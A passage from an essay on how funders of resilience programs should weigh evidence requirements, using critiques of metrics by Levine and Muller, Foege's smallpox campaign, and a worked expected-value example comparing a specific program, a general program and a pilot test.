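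Some critics also object that the Foundation doesn't have to give away a minimum share of its assets. It is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the 5% yearly payout required of most large foundations. At 5%, it would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year, more than 200 times what it gave in 2025. That would stop it from hoarding money, but it wouldn't improve accountability and could easily harm it, because the Foundation would be tempted to pay for whatever is quickest to buy, like the states with their preparedness grants. It would be better for the Foundation to publish results from its first $1 billion in spending before it has to meet a payout requirement.

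### Should unmeasured programs wait?

All of these rules require funders to provide evidence, and people disagree about how much to demand. In the international assessment, Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

One side would withhold funding from programs until they have been measured. GAO took roughly this position on the preparedness grants in 2011. Money creates jobs and expectations, so a program that starts without evidence is hard to stop later. Withholding funding also gives the funder leverage, because recipients have little reason to measure anything once they have been paid.

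Critics argue that requiring numbers deprives some valuable capacities of funding and distorts the rest. Simon Levine, of the Overseas Development Institute in London, made this case in *Assessing resilience: why quantification misses the point* (2014), which deals with poor households facing crises such as drought. A survey can count a family's cattle, but the family's survival may depend on whether relatives take them in. Levine argued that agencies would learn more by studying how particular people cope than by trying to score resilience.

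The historian Jerry Muller collected examples of metrics distorting behavior in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), such as surgeons who avoid very sick patients when their success rates become public. A resilience funder might similarly avoid the hospitals most likely to fail a recovery test, which most need help. Muller also gives favorable examples of measurement, including a project in Michigan hospitals that cut infections from catheters by about two-thirds. Staff there used the numbers to find and fix their own mistakes, and their pay didn't depend on the numbers.

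*House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir of the smallpox campaign, suggests a similar distinction. Heath reports that Zaremba uses it as a guidebook. Early campaigns against smallpox tried to vaccinate at least 80% of the population, an output that was easy to count. In Nigeria in 1966, Foege was short of vaccine, so his team looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. That worked much better, and the team used the number of cases to guide its work. But general resilience has nothing as easy to count as cases of a single disease with visible symptoms.

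Levine's objection is strong against composite scores but much weaker against the seven rules. A funder can set out a causal chain, list its projects, have outsiders read the files and set an expiry date without putting a number on resilience. For example, a funder that wants to slow the loss of trust in what people see online can write down how its grants should help, publish a list of the grants, and ask outsiders in three years whether the explanation still holds. Baselines and tests do need numbers, but a funder can restrict them to tasks with a right answer, such as restoring records. It is reasonable to demand measured performance on those tasks, but not measured impact on rare catastrophes, which no program could supply.

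### A choice between two programs

A hypothetical example shows how much risk reduction each side's advice could give up. A funder can afford only one of two programs. The specific program halves a threat that makes up 20% of total risk, so it cuts total risk by 10%. The general program has an even chance of cutting total risk by 15% or doing nothing, so its expected cut is 7.5%.

On these numbers, a funder who insists on evidence picks the specific program and gets 10 points. One who trusts the broad program gets 7.5 on average. But the funder could also spend a tenth of the budget on a pilot that reveals whether the general program works, then put the rest into the better choice. If effects scale with money, the remaining 90% buys a cut of 13.5 points if the general program works and 9 points from the specific one if it doesn't:

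expected cut = ½ × 13.5 + ½ × 9 = 11.25 points

So running the pilot is better than following either side's advice, as long as the pilot is accurate enough. Suppose its result is correct with probability a, whether or not the program works. Half the time the result favors the general program, which then works with probability a. If the funder follows the result, the expected cut is ½ × 13.5a + ½ × 9.

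| Option | Expected cut in total risk |
| --- | --- |
| Fund the general program now | 7.5 points |
| Fund the specific program now | 10 points |
| Pilot that is always right | 11.25 points |
| Pilot that is right 90% of the time | 10.6 points |
| Pilot that is right 75% of the time | 9.6 points |
| Pilot that is right 60% of the time | 9 points |

The pilot has to be right at least 81% of the time to be worth its cost. If it is right less than 67% of the time, the funder should buy the specific program even after a favorable result, so the pilot wastes a tenth of the budget. A single drill that the staff knew about in advance could easily be that uninformative.

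A pilot can also take so long that it cancels its own benefit. Suppose either program would protect people for the next five years, and nobody gets any protection during the pilot. Funding the specific program now gives 5 × 10 = 50 point-years of reduced risk. Running a perfect one-year pilot first gives 4 × 11.25 = 45. Piloting first is better only if the pilot takes less than seven months. With AI, the results of a slow pilot may also be out of date by the time they arrive.

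But the funder can still protect people while it waits. It could spend half of the first year's money on the specific program and the other half on the pilot, which is still a tenth of the five-year budget. That gives 5 points in the first year. For the remaining four years it funds whichever program is better, for an average of 12.5 points a year. The total is 5 + 4 × 12.5 = 55 point-years, which is more than it would get by starting the specific program and never testing the other. This assumes that the money takes effect in the year it is spent and that the funder can switch programs without losing much. These assumptions fit a cybersecurity subscription better than a laboratory.

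The value of a pilot also depends on whether the general program can run on a smaller budget. If the program is a national response team that needs the entire budget to function, spending a tenth of that budget on a pilot makes the team unaffordable and leaves the funder with 9 points. The funder would do better to test part of such a program or raise the money for the pilot separately.

People who favor broad spending can dispute the even chance of success. If they are right that the general program works 80% of the time, its expected cut is 12 points, which beats the specific program even without a pilot, though a perfect pilot would raise the figure to 12.6. The 15-point cut expected if the general program works is harder to settle. A pilot can show whether hospitals recover faster from scenarios they haven't seen, but someone still has to judge how much of society's total risk that removes.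 The 20% of risk assigned to the specific program's threat is also a matter of judgment.
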